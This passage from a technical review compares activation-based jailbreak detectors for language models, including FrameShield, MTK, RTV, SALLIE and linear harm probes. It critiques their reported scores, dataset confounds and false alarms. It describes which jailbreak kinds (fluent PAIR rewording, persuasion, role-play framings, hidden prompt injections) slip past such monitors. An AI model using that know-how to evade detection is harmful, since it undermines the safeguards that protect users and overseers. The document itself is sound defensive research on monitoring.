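| Vicuna-7B | 0.75 / 0.85 | – | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.76 / 0.86 | – | – | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
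| Mistral-7B | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.64 |

FrameShield-Last has the highest accuracy on all five models, but JBShield matches or beats its F1 on each. JBShield was the only baseline on the three Qwen models. FrameShield-Crit was clearly better than JBShield on Qwen2-0.5B (0.97 against 0.83), equal to it on Qwen2.5-7B and slightly worse on Qwen3-4B.

These scores do not seem to come from the same mix of prompts. If a test contains only jailbreaks, accuracy is the share caught, and an accuracy of *A* always gives an F1 of 2*A*/(1 + *A*). Llama Guard's accuracy of 0.60 would then give an F1 of 0.75, exactly as reported, and its other results and GradSafe's also fit the formula after rounding. FrameShield's results do not fit, since its accuracy of 0.96 on Llama-3-8B would give an F1 of 0.98 rather than the reported 0.86. Those two reported scores are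 possible together only if jailbreaks made up less than a fifth of the prompts, and a detector that never flagged anything would then have an accuracy above 0.8.

JBShield's two scores on Llama-3-8B are also identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for PAIR on that model, so they may come from the earlier experiment. The table is therefore weak evidence that FrameShield is better than the other four methods.

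GradSafe's scores of 0.03 and 0.05 may also reflect a badly placed threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 5% of real users' prompts, GradSafe caught an average of 41% of jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B and 35% on Mistral-7B, across twelve kinds of attack. The gap is large, but the results are not directly comparable because the team used its own adaptation of GradSafe for these models and a different set of jailbreaks.

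### Why framing should not be enough

There is a simple argument that FrameShield should not work at all on a dataset like GoalFrameBench, if the dataset and ReDAct are as intended:

1. Every framing occurs equally often with harmful goals and with benign ones. Statisticians call such a design fully crossed.
2. The framing part of an activation depends only on the prompt's framing.
3. The framing part therefore takes each value equally often for harmful and benign prompts.
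4. So a detector that uses only the framing part flags the same share of both, and its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, whatever its threshold.

For example, suppose a dataset has four framings, one of them a film script, and each framing has 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones. A detector that flags every film script catches 100 of the 400 harmful prompts and also flags 100 of the 400 benign ones. It classifies half of the 800 prompts correctly, 100 harmful and 300 benign.

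FrameShield-Crit's accuracy of 0.74 to 0.94 is well above 0.5, so at least one of the first two premises must be false. Either harmful and benign prompts in GoalFrameBench differ systematically in their framing, or the framing part contains information about the goal. Both are plausible, and how far the results can be trusted depends on which is true.

#### Differences in framing

A detector that uses only framing can do well if some framings occur mostly with harmful goals. Its best possible accuracy depends on how unevenly each framing is split between harmful and harmless goals. If every framing has a 70:30 split in one direction or the other, the detector can't exceed 70%. It could reach the 94% that FrameShield-Crit achieved on Qwen2.5-7B only if framing predicted harm almost perfectly.

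GPT-4.1's rewriting could have introduced such differences. For example, the film scripts about cheating in exams and preventing piracy are supposed to have the same framing, but the harmful one is 85 words long with a "cunning" character, and the benign one is 130 words long with a "clever" character. This is only one pair, but if benign versions were usually longer, prompt length alone would help to separate the two groups, and the framing part may well encode length.

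Some differences may reflect how people really disguise harmful requests. One of the harmful prompts asks for a letter about getting a child into university, "without explicitly mentioning 'bribery' or 'corruption'". That instruction is part of the framing, and few people would have reason to add it to an innocent request. A detector that picked up such features could be useful in practice, unlike one that picked up GPT-4.1's habits, but the overall scores do not show which of the two a detector has learned.

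#### Goal information in the framing part

In Farzam and colleagues' measurements, the goal explains nearly as much of the framing part's variation as the framing does on most models, so information about the goal may be leaking into the framing part. Even a small leak could be enough for FrameShield, because whitening magnifies differences along axes where benign prompts vary little.

A detector can depend entirely on leakage even when the leakage figure is modest. In the earlier example with variances of 16, 3 and 1, suppose a harmful goal shifts the framing part by 3 along the last axis and changes nothing else. On a balanced test, the difference between harmful and benign goals would account for only about a tenth of the total variation in the framing part. But the shift is three standard deviations on that axis, so FrameShield would catch about three quarters of the harmful prompts while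 flagging 5% of the benign ones. Dropping the main axes helps here because they add noise but no information about harm.

Farzam and colleagues do not aim for zero leakage. They also write that removing too much of it could "suppress interaction signals that downstream safety diagnostics may rely on". An interaction signal depends on the goal and the framing together. For example, an assurance that the text is purely fictional might produce different activations after a request for ways to cheat than after a request for ways to prevent piracy.

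This reply gives up the second premise and reasonably explains how FrameShield could succeed. But it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that FrameShield generalises to unseen goals "for free" because it relies only on framing. A detector that relied only on framing could distinguish the two film scripts only by accidental differences in wording. If FrameShield also needs information about the goal to distinguish them, it may fail when a new kind of harmful goal leaves a different trace in the activations.

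To find out how much leakage contributes, Farzam and colleagues could run the same anomaly detector on the goal part and on the original activation, or retrain ReDAct with different leakage penalties and see whether detection gets worse. If the detector worked as well on the goal part, there would be little reason to attribute the signal to framing. The paper's tables include none of these comparisons.

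### Errors on innocent prompts with elaborate framing

The objection matters most for innocent users who write film scripts or novels. To know how FrameShield treats them, we need its error rates for each combination of harmful or benign goal and plain or elaborate framing, but the paper gives only overall accuracy and F1. It divides GoalFrameBench into four "quadrants" by whether the goal is harmful or benign and whether the prompt was made by varying the framing or the goal. These don't match the combinations we need, because all four quadrants contain elaborate prompts.

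The overall scores still provide some evidence about these users. FrameShield-Last flagged 82% of benign prompts on Llama-2-7B, and most of the dataset is elaborate, so it must have flagged a large share of the innocent stories. By the same reasoning, FrameShield-Crit probably flags few of them on Qwen2.5-7B, if the test had roughly the same mix of plain and elaborate prompts as the full dataset.

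*CT0* (2026), a report on an AI system for cybersecurity, gives the kind of result missing here. It tested a fast screening component on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from the dataset introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale*, all in jailbreak style. At one threshold, the component caught 88.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones; at a lower threshold, it caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because flagging every prompt would score 0.90, slightly above the accuracy of about 0.89 at the first threshold.

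Another option is to choose training data that make framing useless as a clue. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a linear probe on harmful and benign prompts and put both kinds in jailbreak templates so that recognising a template would not help the probe. They also tested whether activations reveal harm when the wording reveals little, using harmful and benign requests matched for length and sentence structure. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is not a transformer, a classifier using only surface features reached an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while a probe on the activations reached 0.99. This shows that a detector can pass a nearly crossed test by using information about the goal, which FrameShield is designed to exclude. The requests were not disguised, however, so the test does not show whether the probe would separate the two film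 scripts.

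## Which other departures from normal activity have been used to detect jailbreaks?

FrameShield measures how unusual an activation is in the part meant to carry framing. Other detectors use the whole activation, how it changes across layers, or the predictions that a model's middle layers would make.

Researchers describe several of these methods as anomaly detection, but the methods differ in how much they learn about jailbreaks in advance. A strict anomaly detector learns only from normal inputs. That should help it catch new attacks, because a detector trained on known jailbreaks may recognise only similar prompts. Many detectors fall between these two, learning from plain harmful requests but not from disguised ones. Jailbreaks can also influence a detector indirectly, when researchers use them to choose its layers, settings or threshold.

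### Distance from a reference set

The Mahalanobis distance uses every axis, including those that FrameShield drops. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested it on jailbreaks. They trained a guard model, a version of Gemma 2 9B that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations that included no jailbreaks. They used its final-layer activations on the safe conversations as the reference set. The monitor's score was the guard model's score plus a multiple of the distance from this set.

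With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard model alone caught 46.3% of 583 jailbroken conversations. Adding the distance raised this to 64.7%, while adding a perplexity score instead raised it to 61.1%. Because perplexity gave most of the same gain, many of these jailbreaks may have had unusual wording. Feng and colleagues report one figure for all the attacks combined, so the method's performance on fluent prompts is unclear.

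The distance also produced many false alarms. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing the average share of failures caught.

This remedy may work less well for elaborate framing. Whether a prompt is in Swahili has nothing to do with whether it is harmful, so a monitor can learn to treat Swahili as normal with little loss in detection. But if a developer adds harmless film scripts to the reference set, the film-script request for an exam-cheating guide will also appear more normal.

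*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a much smaller set of numbers. Its detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), computes the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction for the last five tokens at each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. RTV measures the distance from these numbers to two reference groups, 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones. It keeps the smaller distance, so it flags only prompts that are far from both groups. A plain harmful request should pass, as it does with JBShield.

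On Llama-3-8B, with a target false-positive rate of 5%, RTV caught these shares of 50 prompts per attack:

| Attack | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Base64, Zulu, DrAttack, Puzzler, SAA | 100% |
| In-the-wild | 96% |
| GCG | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 72% |
| PAIR | 58% |

As with JBShield, fluently reworded jailbreaks were the hardest to detect. The PAIR figure is based on only 29 prompts and has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Derya and Sunar attribute the misses to PAIR activations being close to those of harmless prompts. Some might instead have been close to those of plain harmful prompts, and RTV's score can't distinguish the two cases. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR prompts left the refusal signal active on a related Llama model, which makes this second explanation possible.

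RTV needs no jailbreaks for calibration, but Derya and Sunar chose one of its three layers because a jailbreak attack they had developed left a strong trace there. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the same source as the harmless reference prompts, so they are an easy test of false alarms.

*TrajGuard* (2026) describes a method that tracks how far activations at selected layers of Llama, Mistral and Vicuna models are from a benign reference set while the model writes its answer.

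### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to detect when a model produces its output through an unusual internal process, even if the input and output seem ordinary. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested this on models trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detector fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer, using only easy questions that mentioned Alice. It then scored each new prompt by the Mahalanobis distance of its probe outputs from that distribution.

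The test then compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions. Both groups differed from the easy reference questions, so the detector could not succeed merely by flagging hard questions. A similar test for jailbreaks would fit a detector to plain benign prompts and then measure how well it separates harmful film scripts from harmless ones.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compared more ways of scoring anomalies. One was the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the trusted examples are packed around a new input and around its neighbours. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once, and counted the active features that had never appeared in the trusted examples. These experiments studied quirky models, so they are more useful as a source of methods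 for jailbreak detection than as evidence that those methods detect jailbreaks.

### Neighbours at every layer

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), from Zhang and colleagues (a different team from JBShield's), compares a new prompt with a reference bank of last-token activations from 800 benign and 800 plain harmful prompts. At each layer, it sorts the whole bank by distance from the new prompt and records the rank of the nearest benign prompt. The rank is 1 if the closest reference is benign, and 4 if three harmful prompts are closer than any benign one.

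Suppose the bank has three benign prompts (B) and three harmful ones (H), and the model has three layers. The table lists the references from nearest to farthest.

| Layer | Harmless question | Rank | Film-script jailbreak | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | B, B, H, B, H, H | 1 | H, B, H, B, H, B | 2 |
| Middle | B, H, B, B, H, H | 1 | H, H, H, B, B, B | 4 |
| Late | B, B, B, H, H, H | 1 | B, H, B, H, B, H | 1 |

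The harmless question follows the path (1, 1, 1) and the jailbreak follows (2, 4, 1). Both have the value 1 at the late layer, so that layer alone would not distinguish them. In practice, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts, so the value at each layer can range from 5.5, when the ten closest references are all benign, to 805.5, when all 800 harmful prompts are closer than any benign one.

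MTK then fits an isolation forest to the paths of benign prompts. An isolation forest is a collection of decision trees that split the data at random values until each example is alone. Unusual examples tend to need fewer splits. If nearly all benign paths have a middle-layer rank of 1, a single split between 1 and 4 separates the jailbreak from them. For a target false-positive rate of 5%, MTK sets the threshold at the anomaly score that 5% of benign prompts exceed.

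Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, ranks don't measure how far away the references are. A harmless prompt in an unfamiliar language could be far from every reference in the bank and still have a benign prompt as its nearest neighbour.

#### Results by attack

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B against ten attacks, with 500 jailbreaks and 500 benign prompts for each attack. The average AUROC was 0.94. The averages below are taken across the four models.

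| Attack | Kind of prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Request with an optimised nonsense suffix | 0.96 |
| TAP | Fluent, refined by an automated tree search | 0.95 |
| PAIR | Fluent, reworded by a second model | 0.95 |
| In-the-wild | Written and shared by people | 0.93 |
| PAP | Fluent, written to persuade the model | 0.91 |

MTK therefore ranked fluent jailbreaks nearly as well as it ranked nonsense strings, though persuasion was the hardest of the ten attacks. Its result on fluent prompts is the best among the detectors considered here that do not learn from jailbreaks. The benign prompts included real users' messages from ToxicChat, which makes the test more realistic than one based on Alpaca.

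The reference bank may have made the test easier. Zhang and colleagues generated every jailbreak from an AdvBench request, and the harmful half of the bank also includes 100 AdvBench requests. They write that the bank and test prompts come from different datasets, but AdvBench was used for both. Some jailbreaks may have been disguised versions of requests already in the bank.

A similar concern is that these attacks may have influenced MTK's settings, even though it learned from no jailbreaks. The default settings performed best on three attacks against Llama-2-7B. The average AUROC was 0.94 with the default 800 references of each kind, compared with 0.84 with 200 and 0.91 with 1,600. Replacing the default isolation forest with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, lowered the average to 0.88.

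MTK caught far fewer jailbreaks when its threshold was set to allow fewer false positives. On GCG prompts, it caught 93% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for PAIR or persuasion.

#### Does a fixed space fail?

Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors fail when they assume that benign prompts and jailbreaks are separable in a fixed space. Their evidence comes from attacks tailored to particular detectors and from harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

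They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested it on GCG jailbreaks and these alarming but harmless prompts. HSF, a small classifier on final-layer activations, flagged 32% of the harmless prompts and caught 38% of the jailbreaks. MTK flagged 2% and caught 95%. SaP, which draws a boundary around safe activations at a single layer, also flagged few of the harmless prompts (3%) and caught 73% of the jailbreaks. HiddenDetect, which measures similarity to a refusal vector, flagged 6% and caught 83%.

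MTK did best, and the evidence suggests that combining many layers can work better than relying on one. The results for SaP and HiddenDetect don't support the broader claim that fixed spaces fail in general. MTK itself turns each prompt into a fixed list of ranks, one per layer, and looks for outliers in the space of those lists.

MTK also had an advantage on these prompts because a quarter of its benign references were alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the test prompts. When the researchers gave the other detectors similar examples, they usually raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer jailbreaks. SaP's detection rate dropped from 73% to 41%. MTK's ranks therefore seem to make better use of such examples. Neither this test nor the main one separately measures performance on harmless prompts with elaborate framing, which caused far more false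 alarms for JBShield than alarming words did.

### Nearest neighbours among known attacks

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) also uses neighbours at many layers, but its reference set contains attacks, which makes it a supervised classifier despite its resemblance to MTK. The set includes about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, in text and images. The malicious examples are jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs designed to override an application's instructions.

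At each layer, SALLIE finds the *k* examples nearest to the prompt and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages the shares over a range of layers. With *k* set to 5, a prompt with four, three and two malicious neighbours at three layers would score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.6. The threshold for text on Phi-3.5, one of the test models, was 0.65, so this prompt would not be flagged.

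Azov and colleagues chose the layers, the threshold and *k* on a separate validation set, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. The table gives the results for text.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 80% | 6% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 70% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 61% | 0.5% |

On Gemma, the false-positive rate was about 60 times the target, which shows that a threshold can work very poorly on new kinds of harmless input. SALLIE missed 20% to 39% of the jailbreaks even though it could compare them with thousands of known attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini, used as a separate model to judge the inputs, was clearly the better detector on text. It missed 7% of the text jailbreaks and had a false-positive rate of about zero, although it takes more computation.

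These figures are hard to relate to concealed jailbreaks. The text jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that contains both plain forbidden requests and methods for disguising them. Azov and colleagues do not separate fluent disguises from other kinds.

An overall score can also hide complete failures. On Gemma, SALLIE missed all 140 images in one set of prompt injections but caught nearly every example in another. On Phi-3.5, it caught every example in both sets.

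### Patterns across prompts, tokens and dimensions

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, summarise the activations of a whole prompt with tensor decomposition. At each layer, they stack the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional array, or tensor, indexed by prompt *n*, token position *t* and activation dimension *j*. They then approximate the array as a sum of 20 patterns:

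*X*(*n*, *t*, *j*) ≈ *a*₁(*n*) *b*₁(*t*) *c*₁(*j*) + … + *a*₂₀(*n*) *b*₂₀(*t*) *c*₂₀(*j*)

For each pattern, *b* describes where in the text it occurs, *c* which dimensions it involves, and *a* how strong it is in each prompt. These strengths give each prompt 20 numbers per layer. A small classifier trained on labelled examples uses them to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-J, several versions of Llama and Mistral, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They report high F1 scores on all of them, often from early layers onward. The jailbreaks mostly used personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules. They did not test GCG or PAIR prompts, so the results can't be used to compare detection of nonsense strings with detection of fluent rewording.

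Two results suggest that the classifier may rely on the style of these prompts. Even early layers, where activations mostly reflect wording, separate the groups well. The method also works on base models such as GPT-J, which have no safety training and so no trained refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. Persona prompts often have distinctive wording, and the tensor's token dimension could also reveal their length.

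Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifier to intervene. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour removed and skipped any layer where the classifier's estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeded 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 benign prompts. The researchers counted a jailbreak as stopped even if the model produced broken text, so these numbers are not detection rates. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play.

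### Uncertainty in the middle layers

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measure how a model's uncertainty changes over the course of a prompt. They use the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to activations from an earlier layer. This gives a probability *p* for every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities measures uncertainty:

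*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. The researchers calculate it at each position and look for a trend. On two of the three models, their best score was the share of steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down and the entropies are 5.0, 4.6, 4.7, 4.1 and 3.9, three of the four steps go down and the score is 0.75.

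The method doesn't train a classifier, but it needs labelled examples to set the direction, which was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues also highlight a layer about 69% of the way through each model because it worked best on average in their experiments.

At that layer, the average AUROC was 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.76 on Gemma-7B. However, the "jailbreaks" were harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and disguised versions were not tested separately. The results therefore provide little evidence about detecting concealed jailbreaks or nonsense strings.

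The results also depended heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. With JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones in style, the average AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, so the harmless prompts usually received the more suspicious scores. The researchers did not control for prompt length, so the trend may partly reflect the difference between short commands and longer messages.

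### Comparing the detectors

The next table shows how each detector uses labelled data and what its tests reveal about fluent jailbreaks and nonsense strings.

| Detector | Data used to build it | Role of jailbreaks | Fluent jailbreaks | GCG strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance with a guard model | 85,000 safe and unsafe conversations | None | 65% of a mixed set caught | Not separated |
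| MTK | 800 benign and 800 plain harmful prompts | None in fitting; possible influence on settings | PAIR: AUROC 0.92–0.98 | AUROC 0.93–0.98 |
| RTV | 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts | Helped to choose layers | PAIR: 58% caught | 88% caught |
| SALLIE | 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples | Reference examples and settings | 61–80% of a mixed set caught | Not separated |
| Tensor decomposition | Labelled benign prompts and jailbreaks | Train the classifier | Role-play: high F1 | Not tested |
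| Entropy trend | Harmless and plain harmful prompts | None | Not tested separately | Not tested |

The rows can't be ranked, because the tests used different models, attacks, harmless prompts and measures. RTV's 58% and MTK's AUROC of 0.94 are both for PAIR on Llama-3-8B, but they can't be compared directly because only the 58% depends on a threshold.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK and seven other detectors on the same prompts, and MTK had the highest AUROC for both PAIR and persuasion on all four models. On Vicuna-7B, its AUROC for PAIR was 0.922, only slightly above the 0.913 of both HiddenDetect and SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a judge. A lead that small could easily depend on the detectors' settings, and the researchers ran the other seven with the settings recommended for them.

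## Do these detectors read harm, or only the look of a prompt?

Many of the detectors described so far learn from harmful prompts in one dataset and harmless prompts in another. A detector trained this way can rely on any consistent difference between the datasets, even one unrelated to harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an extreme case in AdvBench and Alpaca, which JBShield also uses. In that paper's copies of the data, every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99.

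### Near-perfect probes that fail on new data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much probes depend on differences of this kind in *False Sense of Security*. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. The input was the last-layer activation of the prompt's final token in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets.

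They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets that were not used in training. The table gives accuracy for four of the fourteen combinations. For the two harmful datasets in the last columns, accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe flagged as harmful.

| Model | Harmful training data | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
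|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Across all the combinations, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the unfamiliar harmful prompts. The lowest figures are worse than guessing. On Llama-3.1-70B, the probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.4% of AdvBench, so it had learned a cue that was more common in the harmless Dolly prompts than in AdvBench. That cue may have been sentence form, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would miss nearly all of AdvBench. Wang and colleagues did not test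 this explanation separately.

They also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short phrases occur. On familiar data these scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. We therefore can't tell from high accuracy on familiar data whether a probe relies on meaning or on word counts. The probes may still have used meaning, since two classifiers can solve an easy task in different ways. But probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, also reached 94% to 98% on familiar data.

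### Harmless prompts in a harmful pattern

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in each prompt with harmless ones while preserving its grammar and length. For example, a request for a guide to cheating in an exam might become a request for a guide to taking one. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts, depending on the model and datasets.

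GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to remove the original sentence pattern while keeping their meaning. The table shows the results for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

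This is good evidence that the probes relied on sentence patterns, but one weakness of the experiment is the quality of the rewrites. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and gave the example of changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A language model might reasonably treat such a phrase as a misspelt harmful request. They do not report whether people, or the models themselves, judged the rewrites to be harmless.

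The other weakness is that they report the paraphrasing test only for harmless prompts. The probes in the earlier experiment classified most unfamiliar text as harmless, so their accuracy might have recovered partly because the paraphrased wording was unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would have shown whether the probes missed them once the pattern was gone.

Alarming words caused errors too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in the harmless half of the XSTest benchmark, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

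### Is the harm signal missing, or only unused?

Wang and colleagues repeated the rewriting test on Gemma with logistic regression and a small neural network. Both had 99% accuracy on familiar data and roughly 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. They concluded that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. But all three kinds of classifier learned from the same data, in which harm and style always occurred together, so the data could equally be the cause.

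A probe can fail in this way even when harm can be read perfectly from the activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The second is 3 for prompts written in the style of the harmful dataset and −3 for prompts written in the style of the harmless one. If the training data contain only the first two rows of the table, the boundary with the widest margin gives the two numbers weights of 1 and 3, and the probe flags prompts with positive scores.

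| Prompt | Activation | Probe's score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal, harmful dataset's style | (1, 3) | 10 | Yes |
| Harmless goal, harmless dataset's style | (−1, −3) | −10 | Yes |
| Harmful goal, harmless dataset's style | (1, −3) | −8 | No |
| Harmless goal, harmful dataset's style | (−1, 3) | 8 | No |

Like the real probes, this probe misses harmful prompts in a new style and flags harmless prompts in a familiar one. A probe that used only the first number would get all four right, but it fits the training data no better. The experiments therefore show what the real probes learned from their datasets, but they don't rule out a harm signal in the activations.

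When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This doesn't settle the matter either, because being asked may lead a model to make a judgement it otherwise wouldn't. The researchers also report no such test on the rewrites or XSTest, so the models' answers could be based partly on alarming words.

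Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the axes of greatest variation. Harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites formed overlapping clusters, which the researchers took as a sign that structure shapes the activations more than meaning does. But such a plot can easily miss a harm signal. In the smaller models that Llorente-Saguer studied, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was at an average angle of 82 degrees to the main axis of variation among harmless ones, so a plot dominated by that axis would hardly show it.

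#### Evidence for a signal that transfers

After removing the prompts' final punctuation, Llorente-Saguer computed a direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of 12 models, most with around a billion parameters. Llorente-Saguer then tested the direction on harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which weren't used to compute it. The average AUROC was 0.96 against Alpaca prompts and about 0.98 against XSTest's harmless ones. Results were within 0.003 of these for versions of the models whose refusal direction had been removed. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the model being about to refuse, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding of a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction.

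Scores were unexpectedly higher with XSTest's harmless prompts than with ordinary instructions, even though the alarming words in XSTest's prompts should make them harder to tell from harmful ones. XSTest's harmless prompts are often short questions, so sentence form may have helped here too. Including XSTest's own harmful prompts, which have the same form and alarming words, would have made the test stricter.

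Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models that had not yet had chat training. Each test used a type of prompt missing from the training data, together with its harmful counterparts. For comparison, Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the text alone, using words, word pairs, short character sequences or length. Of these classifiers, the one using character sequences performed best.

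| Test | Probes, AUROC | Best text-only classifier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unseen types of prompt | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 |
| OR-Bench, a different dataset | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly used something beyond the words. On OR-Bench, their lead over the text-only classifier mostly disappeared for two of the four models, falling from 0.18 to 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.17 to 0.06 on Qwen2.5-14B. It fell less on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 0.15 to 0.11, and stayed at about 0.20 on Qwen2.5-32B. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

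These results suggest that activations carry information about harm in plain requests, mixed with information about wording, and that detectors trained in the ordinary way often learn both. None of the tests included harmful goals hidden in elaborate framing, where the wording is more misleading.

### Leaving out whole datasets

More varied training data is one possible remedy. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts. The harmful prompts included plain requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or other documents that a model processes.

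Fomin compared two ways of testing a linear probe. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random, so the probe trains on some prompts from every dataset. A leave-one-dataset-out test trains the probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

| Model | Cross-validation, AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
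| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop is much smaller than in the study by Wang and colleagues, which suggests that varied data help, although the measures differ. But results varied widely between datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, though both contain harmful requests. When Fomin left both datasets out of training, accuracy on the pair fell from 71% to 45%. Much of the success on AdvBench may therefore have come from training on a similar dataset.

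The probe was 79% accurate on WildJailbreak, which contains role-play and other elaborate framings. About 91% of those prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have scored higher. We can learn little from this figure about how the probe treats innocent prompts in the same style.

The best token to probe also depended on the kind of attack. Moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the last token of the whole prompt raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65% and on WildJailbreak from 79% to 86%. But it lowered accuracy on instructions hidden in emails from 71% to 29%.

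#### Why the drop is hard to remove

Six of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset is enough to label their prompts correctly. Fomin trained a classifier on the same activations the probe uses, and it correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time.

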